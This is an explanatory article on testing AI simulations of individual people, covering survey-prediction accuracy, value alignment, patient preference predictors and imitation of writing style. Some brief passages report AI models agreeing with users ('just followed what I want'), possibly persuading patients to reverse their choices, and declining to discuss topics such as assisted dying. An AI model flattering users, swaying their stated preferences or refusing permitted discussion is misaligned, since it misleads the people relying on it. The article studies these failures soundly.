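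Park and colleagues report both kinds of correlation, and the gap between them is large. Across each participant's five personality scores, the interview-based simulations had a correlation of 0.83 with the real profile. Across participants within each trait, the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.86 when participants retook the test. In the money games, the correlation was 0.48 across each person's five choices but only 0.11 across people within each game. Most of the 0.48 came from predicting that people give more in some games than in others.

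Zhang and Ma found the same pattern. Their twins scored between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent on the Twin-2K-500 tasks, about as well as Toubia's original twins, and had medium to large correlations across questions. But most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks the correlations were no better than chance.

They also ran psychometric checks, which test whether a set of questions measures the same trait in twins as in people. Human answers to a personality questionnaire tend to form clusters, one for each trait. The twins' answers often formed roughly the same clusters. However, more than half of the questions differed between twins and people in how strongly they were tied to their trait, and no comparison passed the test for equal strength. Ruth's niece therefore could not give the simulation a personality test and treat the result as Ruth's score.

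### Item mean, personal deviation and noise

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measure how much of an answer is personal in the first place. They divide person *p*'s answer to question *i* on occasion *t* as follows:

answer = *m*ᵢ + *u*ₚ + *v*ₚᵢ + *e*ₚᵢₜ.

Here *m*ᵢ is the item mean, and *u*ₚ is the person's general tendency to give higher or lower answers than others. The question-specific signal, *v*ₚᵢ, is their lasting deviation on that question, and *e*ₚᵢₜ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next.

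The table about saving, lending and banks gives simple estimates of all four. Ruth's two answers to each question average 6, 8 and 4. Subtracting the item means of 6, 5 and 4 leaves 0, +3 and 0. These differences average +1, which is her general tendency. Subtracting it leaves question-specific deviations of −1, +2 and −1. Her first answers differed from her own averages by +1, −1 and 0, which is noise. Her first answer on lending is therefore 5 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 7. The same steps work for her friends.

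| | General tendency | Question-specific: saving, lending, banks | Noise in the first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +1 | −1, +2, −1 | +1, −1, 0 |
| Ann | 0 | −1, −1, +2 | 0, +1, −1 |
| Colin | −1 | +2, −1, −1 | −1, 0, +1 |

Squaring the entries shows how much each part contributes. General tendency adds 6 in total, because it applies to all three questions. The question-specific deviations add 18 and the noise adds 6. Of the total of 30, 24 is stable, or 80 per cent. (An average of only two answers still contains some noise, so Ahn and colleagues estimate the shares with a statistical model.)

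In this example, predicting the item mean for everyone gives an average error of 0.9 points against the first answers. The three people's own second answers differ from their first by 1.3 points on average. A simulation could therefore be more accurate than the retest while containing no information about Ruth, Ann or Colin.

Ahn and colleagues rescored published simulations in four datasets. In every one, the item mean, which is the average of other participants' answers to the same question, was more accurate than the simulations. In Twin-2K-500 it reached 92.6 per cent of retest agreement, while the simulated twins reached 89.0 per cent. The twins did not have the other participants' answers, but the item mean used no information about the person.

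Twin-2K-500 also shows how much the twins could have predicted, because participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. In their answers, 61.2 per cent of the variation left after removing item means was stable. No simulation could explain more than this, since the rest changed between occasions. General tendency accounted for 6.4 of those 61.2 percentage points and question-specific signal for the other 54.8. Twins with a participant's full record explained 5.3 per cent of the variation.

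The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific signal. A participant's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent, and would have recovered more without noise in that answer. So people have lasting and rather particular opinions, and the twins missed most of them.

The twins recovered little, but what they recovered was specific to each person. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the best twins explained 4.4 per cent of the variation. This fell below 0.04 per cent when Ahn and colleagues reassigned each twin's answers to a different participant. The records may have contained more information than the model used. An ordinary regression on the same Twin-2K-500 records explained 15.4 per cent, although it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each test question.

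Fine-tuning made the twins worse at predicting individuals. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, its new answers varied almost as much as people's do, but it often gave unusual answers for the wrong people. The question-specific signal it recovered fell from 4.3 points of the variation to 1.7. For a fine-tuned model in Twin-2K-500, the signal fell from 5.7 points to 0.5.

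Park and colleagues, by contrast, gained from fine-tuning. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent when they trained it on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions. Ahn and colleagues found that a model trained on 170 social science experiments predicted individuals better than an untuned model in those experiments, but about the same or worse in 40 new ones. Fine-tuning of this kind seems to help with questions the model has trained on, which may explain Park and colleagues' gain. It does not explain the loss in Twin-2K-500 very well, though the model there was small and only lightly trained, on 500 people. None of these studies tested fine-tuning on one person's own messages.

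### Why the results differ

Park and colleagues' simulations scored 13.5 points higher than always guessing the most common answer, while the Twin-2K-500 twins scored lower than always guessing each question's average answer. Part of this difference comes from how the answers were scored. Random guessing scored 35 per cent when only exact matches counted, but 63 per cent with partial credit, which leaves much less room for personal information to improve the score. Peng and colleagues' participants also answered the new questions only once, so we don't know how consistent their answers would have been.

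Scoring cannot explain the whole gap between the two studies, because Park and colleagues' simulations also did well when compared across people. On survey questions with ordered options, their fullest simulations had a correlation of 0.64 with participants' answers, compared with 0.76 for the participants' own retest. Park and colleagues estimated the correlation between the underlying opinions, which tends to give higher figures than the ordinary calculation, but 0.64 is still far above Peng and colleagues' 0.197.

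The choice of model matters less than one might expect. With the older GPT-4o, adding interviews and surveys to demographics raised Park and colleagues' accuracy from 56.2 to 68.3 per cent. With Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy started higher and also rose by about 12 points. Peng and colleagues found that neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-4.1.

The amount of material wasn't decisive either. Park and colleagues' survey-based simulations used fewer than half as many answers as the Twin-2K-500 twins, yet they did as well as the interview-based simulations.

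The most likely explanation is how closely the material relates to the questions. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had a model check whether the interview contained the answer to each survey question. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and stated or implied it for four in ten. Participants' other survey answers stated or implied it for more than half. The Twin-2K-500 records consist largely of personality questions and reasoning tests, which give little indication of how someone feels about an algorithm that screens job applicants.

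Other results point the same way. In Twin-2K-500, the twins recovered question-specific signal amounting to 13.4 points of the variation on ten policy-support questions but only 0.4 points on 29 others, although people's opinions were about equally stable on both. Zhang and Ma found that twins given only the answers related to personality predicted personality almost as well as twins given everything. In Jia and colleagues' Dutch panel, where the earlier answers came from different surveys, the best simulations beat a model with no personal data by only about six points. Even so, the interviews in Park and colleagues' study contributed something beyond clear clues. Simulations based on them still beat demographics by five points on questions whose answers the interviews neither stated nor clearly implied.

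Outsiders can check only part of Park and colleagues' work. Park and colleagues share the survey answers and the simulations' answers with researchers, but have not publicly released the interviews, for privacy reasons. Between the first analyses and the revisions, three of the team founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The Twin-2K-500 data is public, so Ahn and colleagues were able to rescore it.

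### Testing a single target

Ruth's niece has only one target, so she cannot calculate the most common answer or the mean answer to each question from her own data. The simplest solution is to take the questions from a large national survey and use its published results instead. Park and colleagues tried this with the 2022 General Social Survey. The survey's most common answers matched their participants' answers 56.3 per cent of the time on the 132 questions that both had used. This was slightly below the 59.3 per cent for the most common answers in their own sample, measured on all 150 questions. A published baseline may therefore be a little too easy to beat, especially if the survey is old or from another country.

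The niece also cannot calculate a correlation across people, but she can calculate one across questions. For each question, she can subtract the published average from both Ruth's answer and the simulation's, then correlate the two lists of deviations. A simulation could no longer score well by always giving the average answer. This calculation also removes Ruth's general tendency to choose high or low numbers, since adding the same amount to every deviation leaves a correlation unchanged. The remaining variation reflects how Ruth differs from the average on particular questions, mixed with noise.

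A short test will not settle much. Suppose Ruth answers 150 questions and the simulation gives the commonest answer to 100 of them. Those questions cannot show whether it beats the baseline. On the other 50, the simulation matches Ruth 30 times, the commonest answer matches her 12 times, and neither does 8 times. The simulation leads by 18 questions, or 12 percentage points. With *w* wins and *l* losses out of *n* questions, the standard error of the lead is

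√(*w* + *l* − (*w* − *l*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(42 − 2.2) / 150 = 0.042.

The true lead probably lies between 4 and 20 points. With only 20 questions and the same rates, the margin of error would be about 23 points either way, so the niece could not tell whether the simulation had learned anything about her aunt.

She can check for stereotyping by building a second simulation given only Ruth's age, sex, former job and politics. If this simulation does as well as the full one, the messages and interviews have added nothing that this test can detect. The two friends from the depot could also answer the same questions. Ruth's simulation should match her answers better than theirs, even though all three drove buses and probably have a good deal in common.

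An overall score can hide the failures that matter most. The niece wants advice on family and money, so she should score those topics separately, with enough questions on each to make the scores meaningful. She should also look at the questions on which Ruth disagrees with most people, where a simulation that always gives the most common answer would score zero. She should count both how many of Ruth's unusual answers the simulation reproduces and how many of its own unusual answers match hers, to avoid rewarding a simulation that disagrees with the majority at random.

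Running the simulation again is no substitute for asking Ruth again. When Park and colleagues ran their interview-based simulations twice, the simulations gave the same survey answer 96 per cent of the time, while the people they simulated repeated only 80 per cent of their own answers. The simulation's consistency doesn't show whether its answers are right, and Ruth may be less certain than it makes her sound.

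Peter is dead and cannot answer questions. Someone who has not seen the simulation's replies could turn opinions from his held-out messages into multiple-choice questions, but there may be only a few dozen. If he discussed a subject in two different years, comparing the messages gives a rough idea of how settled his view was. Nora, his widow, should not use the 79.5 per cent retest agreement from Park and colleagues for Peter, because nobody knows how consistent he was. Their participants repeated 86 per cent of their answers about background and work but only 74 per cent of those about confidence in institutions. She should report the simulation's accuracy next to the baseline, without dividing it by a retest figure. Her own guesses about how he would have answered could supplement the test, but a match would show only that the simulation agrees with her.

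## Testing whether the simulation shares the person's values

Ruth's simulation could match most of her survey answers and still tell her niece not to lend any money. A survey might ask whether people should look after their families and whether they should live within their means. Ruth would agree with both, and so would most people and almost any language model. Her answers wouldn't show which she puts first when the two conflict.

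Values also show in the reasons people give and in what they do, which don't always agree. Suppose Ruth tells an interviewer that she never lends money she might need, because debt ruins friendships, but her texts show that she once cancelled a holiday to help a friend with the rent. A simulation that repeats the interview will reproduce her stated reasons but misrepresent her conduct. A simulation might also make the same choice as Ruth for a reason she would reject. For example, it might advise Ruth's niece to lend her brother money, as Ruth would, but only because he will owe her a favour. That reply counts as a match, but the simulation will go wrong if the brother can't return favours. The builder should therefore score choices and reasons separately, and ask Ruth whether she would give those reasons herself.

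### Which version of the person counts

Years ago Ruth reported a colleague for drinking before a shift. She now thinks she should have spoken to him first. When she reported him she put rules above loyalty, an order she would now reverse. Before testing the simulation, the builder has to decide whether it should match what Ruth did or what she now thinks she should have done.

Doctors and computer scientists planning a tool for resuscitation decisions faced the same problem. In a BMJ blog post, they asked whether the tool should predict the instruction in a patient's file or the one the patient would have wanted there. People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients kept the same wishes about end-of-life care, but about 30 per cent changed them unpredictably.

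When Ruth's simulation advises her niece, it makes sense to judge it by what Ruth would endorse today after thinking it over, because she is alive and the builder can ask her. Nora can't ask Peter, but she can test his simulation against his dated statements and decisions. Any claim about what he would have concluded on reflection is her own guess.

### Questionnaires, forced choices, dilemmas and records

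The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished ten basic values, including security, benevolence and self-direction. His Portrait Values Questionnaire describes 40 people in a sentence or two each. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), as *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract a respondent's average rating from the score for each value. If Ruth averages 4.8 overall, 5.6 on benevolence and 5.4 on security, her adjusted scores are +0.8 for benevolence and +0.6 for security. That 0.2 difference is little evidence of what she would do if a friend needed her savings.

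*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) combines a values questionnaire with measures closer to behavior. They include the likelihood of donating to various causes, a game in which the player chooses between keeping money and giving it to charity, and questions about how often people do everyday things that express a value. A simulation can only report what it would do, so its answers are best compared with what the person actually did.

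Forced choices measure the ranking directly. In a discrete choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several attributes. If option A has the amount *a*ₖ of attribute *k* and option B has *b*ₖ, a common model gives the probability of choosing A as

1 / (1 + exp(−Σₖ *w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ))).

The weights *w*ₖ show how much each attribute matters to the person, and the ratio of two weights shows how much of one attribute the person would give up for one unit of the other. Suppose Ruth gives a weight of 3 to a friend keeping their flat and −0.5 to each £100 of lost savings. She would then give up to 3 / 0.5 × £100 = £600 to keep the friend housed.

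Moral dilemmas can include considerations that are hard to quantify, but a dilemma with only two options can't show whether someone would prefer a compromise. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 71 per cent of 1,745 participants chose a compromise in at least one version of a war dilemma. In the paper's own tests, both people and models consistently preferred compromises. Builders should include compromise options, then drop any dilemma in which nearly everyone chooses the compromise, because that dilemma can't distinguish Ruth from anyone else.

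How a dilemma is presented can also affect a model's judgment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that small edits to a dilemma had little effect on whom models blamed. Changing the point of view or asking for the explanation before the verdict systematically shifted blame, especially in borderline cases. A builder should present each dilemma to the simulation in several forms and check that its choice stays the same.

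Records of real decisions have the advantage that the person had to give something up, but they rarely show the alternatives. Ruth's small donations to charity might mean that she cares little about strangers, or that she can't afford to give more on a bus driver's pension.

### Predicting one person's moral choices

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could learn an individual's priorities from examples. It used data from 132 people who had each decided 40 times which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model saw 20 of a person's decisions and predicted the other 20.

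| Predictor | Accuracy without the person's decisions | Accuracy with 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Eight language models | 54–64% | 51–64% |
| Decision tree fitted to that person | – | 77% |
| Small neural network fitted to that person | – | 82% |

Guessing at random would score 50 per cent. Seeing the examples helped four of the language models and hurt the other four, and the largest gain was about six points. The fitted predictors show that each person's 20 decisions contained plenty of information that the language models failed to use. Newer models might do better. The fitted predictors also had an easy format because three numbers described each patient, and Ruth's family quarrels don't come in that form. But where a target has made many choices of the same kind, the builder should fit a simple statistical model to them and check whether the simulation outperforms it.

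Two studies of GPT-4 look more encouraging. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested whether it could predict choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 examples of a patient's choices, it correctly predicted 70.5 per cent of 20 new ones. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by the same team, tested its predictions of choices between kidneys that differed in waiting time and in how long they would work. Its accuracy was 75.5 per cent after one earlier choice and 80.0 per cent after five.

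The patients in both studies were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers, and their choices were probably more orderly than real people's. GPT-4's score of 75.5 per cent after a single example suggests that it mostly relied on what nearly anyone would want, such as a kidney that works for longer. Neither result shows that it could tell one real patient's values from another's. Park and colleagues interviewed real people, but the interviews hadn't helped in the money games.

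### How well relatives speak for patients

Medicine has the most evidence about speaking for someone who can't be asked. When a patient is too ill to decide, doctors often turn to a relative, called a surrogate, who is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. To test surrogates, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a healthy or still competent person and record which treatments that person would want, while the surrogate separately predicts the answers. In one scenario, the patient was in a coma after a stroke, breathing by machine and unlikely to wake, and participants were asked whether doctors should try to restart the heart if it stopped.

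Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

Later evidence is mixed on whether discussion helps surrogates know a patient's preferences. In the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviewed, median agreement between surrogates and patients was 71 per cent (range 33 to 100). In one of them, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. *I Wish I Knew* cites a study of couples in which planning for future care did not significantly predict how well people knew their partner's preferences.

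Even 68 per cent may flatter the relatives, because many patients want the same thing. A study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about a drug that dissolves clots. Patients and surrogates agreed 96 per cent of the time, but 97.5 per cent of each group wanted the drug. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

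κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₑ = 0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951, so κ is only 0.18 (1 is perfect agreement). The surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused the drug.

A simple rule can predict a patient's treatment choices about as accurately as relatives can. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) predicted that every patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, while surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent on the same scenarios, which were easier than average. As with digital twins, a prediction that used no personal information was hard to beat.

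Surrogates' own wishes seem to cause some of their errors. *Research Advance Directives* cites a study by Marks and Arkes in which 62.5 per cent of surrogates' judgements reflected what the surrogates themselves wanted for the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates meant to respect their partners' wishes but could not entirely set their own aside.

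### The personalised patient preference predictor

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed replacing the crude rule with a predictor that uses surveys of people similar to the patient. Critics objected that a prediction from someone's age and religion doesn't respect them as an individual. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own writing and records. It would predict what the patient wanted when last able to decide, and relatives and doctors would weigh the prediction alongside other evidence.

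Georg Starke and Ralf Jox objected that such a model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite ones. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, call this a technical problem because developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. They also cite the 85 per cent ratio from the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study, but it came from survey questions, so it is weak evidence that a model can predict how a patient would make life-and-death trade-offs.

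Starke and Jox also argued that respecting patients requires understanding their reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing what a patient wanted is useful even if nobody knows why, and that a model can cite evidence for people to judge. In their example, John once emailed a friend that he would never want to live like the friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. Relatives could weigh that email against everything else they knew about John.

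*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that people can consult any relevant evidence of a patient's wishes without a simulation, and that when the records contain none, the model has to extrapolate from unrelated material. The point about extrapolation is persuasive, but finding one relevant email in thirty years of correspondence is still useful, though a search tool could do that without speaking as John.

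The accuracy a predictor needs depends on how it is used. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that it should clearly outperform relatives if doctors use it to question the relatives' judgement or settle disputes between them. For a patient with no relatives, matching a typical surrogate might be enough. The predictor could also draft an advance directive, a document stating someone's wishes about future care. That use seems the safest, because the person can correct the draft while still able to.

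Starke and Jox later helped build a predictor that did not use a language model. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation. Their models predicted correctly up to 70.6 per cent of the time, more often than the participants' partners did. Earp and colleagues had not finished testing a detailed prototype of their own design by April 2026.

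*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o. Fifteen people gave the model their priorities for daily life and medical care, then decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios. After each decision, they saw the model's recommendation and its reasoning. They said they agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 87 per cent, but nine of those were the opposite of what they had just chosen. The recommendations matched their original choices 56 times, or 75 per cent. Predicting the group's more common choice in each scenario would have matched 53 times.

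In the nine reversals, the model's reasoning may have helped people see what they really wanted, or it may have persuaded them to choose something else. A builder should record the target's answers before showing them the simulation's, and score the simulation only against those earlier answers.

Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported using predictors but wanted to decide for themselves how to use them. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on a guess about the patient's wishes.

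### How the base model's values show through

The underlying model's tendencies influence a simulation, much as relatives' own wishes would. Developers train commercial models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and describing Ruth in the prompt doesn't undo that training. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), models from different families began with different preferences for aggressive medical treatment and shifted only partway toward a patient's stated values when those differed. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave models personas and asked them to judge people's accounts of their own moral dilemmas. All but one model blamed the narrator more than human judges did. Digital twins show a similar bias when they give more trusting answers than the people they simulate.

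Models can also be too decisive. In a separate experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, people chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent for the models. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option. If Ruth would be torn over a decision, a confident answer from her simulation is wrong, even if she might eventually have made the same choice.

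Selfishness is particularly hard to simulate. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other language models looked for inconsistencies and scored the performances, starting at 5 and deducting points.

| Characters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
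| Villains | 2.62 |

Models had the most trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with open aggression. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Their evidence fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because they did not compare the same model with and without the training, and the models that scored the results may have had similar weaknesses. For simulations of real people, the sharp drop in scores when the character is an egoist matters more than the low score for villains, because few people resemble villains, but many loved relatives were vain, held grudges or put themselves first. A simulation may subtly make them seem better than they were.

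The model's tendency to agree with the user causes a different error. A participant in Sim and colleagues' study complained that the model "just followed what I want". Ruth's niece can check for this by asking about the same loan in two separate chats, sounding keen to lend in one and reluctant in the other. The simulated Ruth should give the same advice in both if the facts are the same.

If Ruth has firm views on assisted dying, her simulation might decline to discuss them or suggest speaking to a professional. The builder should count each refusal as a miss when Ruth would have answered, because leaving refusals out of the score would hide failures on the subjects where her values matter most.

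### A test for the base model's pull

The simulation's mistakes can show whether it leans towards the base model. Suppose Ruth answers 60 questions about trade-offs, each with four options. In one, a friend asks to borrow her emergency savings, and Ruth can lend all of the money, lend half, refuse, or refuse and offer the spare room. The simulation answers the same questions, and so does the bare model, which is the base model without any information about Ruth. On 24 questions, both the simulation and the bare model choose differently from Ruth.

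Each of these questions has three wrong options, and the bare model chose one of them. If the simulation's 24 misses were equally likely to land on any wrong option, about 8 would match the bare model's choice, but 17 do. The chance of 17 or more matches would be about 1 in 5,000.

To estimate the size of the pull, suppose a share *q* of the misses copies the bare model's answer and the rest are spread evenly over the three wrong answers. Then *q* + (1 − *q*)/3 = 17/24, so *q* = 0.56. By this estimate, 13 or 14 of the 17 matches are copies, and the other three or four are coincidence.

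This is good evidence that the simulation's errors resemble the bare model's choices, but it doesn't show why. Some wrong options are more tempting than others. Lending half the money might appeal to most people, including a friend trying to guess Ruth's answer. A builder who has other people's answers can make a better comparison by finding, for each of the 24 questions, what share of the people who disagreed with Ruth chose the bare model's option. If those shares add up to 14 instead of 8, then 17 matches are unremarkable.

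The records may also lack evidence on some questions, so the simulation has only the bare model's defaults to use. For each miss, the builder should check whether the prompt contained relevant evidence. If Ruth's texts clearly pointed to her choice and the simulation still gave the bare model's answer, adding more material is unlikely to fix the problem.

Rebuilding the simulation on a different base model gives a stronger test of the cause. The builder uses the same records and looks at questions where Ruth and the two bare models all give different answers. If the simulation's wrong answers change to match the new model's, the base model is responsible. The test can't separate the effects of safety training from those of the model's initial training text. It also doesn't measure how closely the simulation matches Ruth overall, since it might have matched her on all of the other 36 questions.

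## Testing written style and spoken voice

The base model has writing habits as well as values, and these can appear in its output even when the prompt is full of Ruth's messages. To measure this, a builder needs a description of how Ruth writes that doesn't depend on her topic.

### Habits that identify a writer

Function words, such as "the", "of", "but" and "which", are among the most useful clues to who wrote a text. People use them constantly, whatever the subject, and rarely think about them. Ruth might write "but" twice as often as her niece. Punctuation, sentence length and habitual phrases also differ from person to person.

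*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes a murder case that depended on one such habit. In 2012 Jamie Starbuck killed his wife, Debbie, and for almost three years he sent emails in her name to her family and friends. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied how often she used them, but forensic linguists found that his had a different grammatical function from hers.

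Some writing habits change depending on who the reader is, so the builder should compare the simulation's chats with the niece against messages Ruth wrote to the niece, not messages she wrote to the depot friends.

### How software compares two styles

Authorship attribution means picking the most likely writer from a list of candidates, while authorship verification means judging whether the same person wrote two texts. Verification is harder for a simulation to pass, because a reply can be closer to Ruth's writing than to anyone else's on the list and still be unlike hers.

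Some verification methods work directly on words. One of them, LambdaG, replaces most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels. "Give him the money and hide the good biscuits" becomes something like "VERB him the NOUN and VERB the ADJECTIVE NOUN". The program then computes

λ = log [*P*(text | Ruth's patterns) / *P*(text | other people's patterns)].

A positive λ is evidence that Ruth wrote the text. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea with whole language models in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*. They trained eight small models from scratch, each on one author's books, and each model predicted its own author's unseen text better than the other authors' text.

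Other methods use a style embedding, a model that turns a text into a vector, as the embedding models in retrieval software do. It is trained on many texts by known authors to place texts by the same person close together, whatever their topic. LUAR, a widely used style embedding, was trained on Reddit posts. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. This distance measures how different the texts are but doesn't identify which writing habits differ.

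### Six models and 100 reviewers

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) used LUAR to test six models on Amazon reviews of about 700 words each. They began with 2,144 people who had written at least six reviews. By LUAR's measure, two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two kinds of pair, although some pairs fell on the wrong side.

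They then chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles, whose own reviews were only 0.131 apart on average. Each time, a model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a new one about a different product category. A short prompt asked the model to learn the person's style, while a longer one mentioned features such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary and forbade copying sentences or phrases. With two sets of samples per reviewer and two prompts, each model wrote 400 reviews.

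| Writer | Mean distance from samples: short prompt, long prompt | Below the threshold | Sentences identical to the samples: short prompt, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31, 0.30 | 32.5% | 743, 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38, 0.37 | 2.5% | 11, 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45, 0.53 | 1.5% | 38, 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0% | 2, 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.47, 0.45 | 0% | 13, 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0% | 34, 47 |

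Claude's reviews were about as far from the samples as a stranger's would have been, and reviews by Grok, DeepSeek and the two GPT models were further away. The longer prompt barely helped any model and made Grok's reviews clearly worse.

For every model except DeepSeek, reviewers with more consistent styles were significantly easier to imitate. An unusual style made no reliable difference. Since all 100 reviewers were unusually consistent, the models would probably have done worse with ordinary reviewers. But Gupta and Ishihara ran the tests in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer models may be better imitators.

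### A text that passes by copying

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. It reproduced nearly four sentences per review word for word, and telling it not to copy made little difference.

Suppose a generated review is 0.24 from its samples. It passes, because 0.24 is below 0.265. The builder then checks it for copied phrases by splitting each sentence into overlapping sequences of three words. If *A* is the set of sequences in a generated sentence and *B* the set in a sample sentence, their overlap is

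|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

In one of Gupta and Ishihara's examples, the generated sentence was "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part", and the sample was "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". The generated sentence contains eight three-word sequences and the sample contains seven. Five of these appear in both, and there are ten distinct sequences in total, so the overlap is 5/10, or 0.5.

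One such sentence would prove little, because people repeat themselves. On average, fewer than one sentence in each human review had an overlap above 0.3 with the same reviewer's other reviews, compared with about ten in each of Gemini's. If the review with a distance of 0.24 also contains ten, it fails the check. The builder can then delete the copied sentences and measure the distance again. If the distance rises to 0.33, the review had passed because of the copying.

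A simulation of Ruth may quote her, but quoting doesn't show that it can write a new sentence as she would. Banning all repetition would be a mistake, though, because a simulation that never repeats Ruth's stock phrases is unlike her. The reviewers occasionally reused whole sentences, while the Claude and GPT models hardly ever did.

### Emails, blogs and text messages

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' imitations of 400 everyday authors. Each model received a neutral summary of a real text and wrote its own version, with either five samples of the author's writing or none. Verification software then compared this version with the original. The table shows how often the software attributed both texts to the same author, as a range across models.

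| Genre | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The high figures for news are weak evidence that the models can imitate a particular writer, because they did almost as well without any writing samples. Each generated article shared its content with the original, and news writing leaves less room for personal habits. Blogs are a better guide to how a simulation of Ruth might do, and the software rejected about four in five blog imitations.

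Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. For blogs, the share that passed fell from 19 to 10 per cent. Retrieval selects passages by topic, so a builder who uses it for facts and opinions should also keep a varied set of Ruth's messages in the prompt as samples of her style.

In a stricter test, Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite another person's text in a target author's style, so that shared content could not help the model pass. The target authors had written emails, text messages or tweets. The four kinds of prompt ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted three plans, voted for one, wrote five versions and voted again. Six verification methods rejected most of the rewrites, and no kind of prompt was consistently better than the others.

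Zeng and Nini also found that some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than writing by the wrong human. With emails, LUAR rejected the imitations 69 per cent more often. One likely reason is that, in all three genres, GPT-4o used a wider range of words than the targets did and repeated itself less. The methods may therefore have been detecting machine writing as much as the absence of the target's habits.

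*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found more evidence of this with 50 bloggers and two fairly small models. Measured by LUAR across five posts, two samples by the same blogger were 0.24 apart on average, and samples by different bloggers were 0.37 apart. The main model's imitations were between 0.49 and 0.52 from their targets, so they were less like the target than another blogger's posts were on average. The imitations still looked like a model's writing, but the model did change its style for each blogger. Two imitations of the same blogger were closer to each other than two imitations of different bloggers 92 per cent of the time.

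A language model is a poor judge of these imitations if a language model also wrote the style description. Sawant had one model summarise each blogger's style for the prompt and another list five traits to look for in the results. Texts written from the summaries showed 54 per cent of the traits, but the bloggers' real posts showed only 43 per cent. The imitations probably scored higher because both models had picked out the same obvious features.

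### Recognising a reply and writing one

*TwinVoice* tests both whether a model can recognise a person's reply and whether it can write one. In the part based on Chinese social media, the model reads a user's earlier posts and chooses that user's real reply from four options. The other three are real replies by other people to similar posts. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, scoring 53.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

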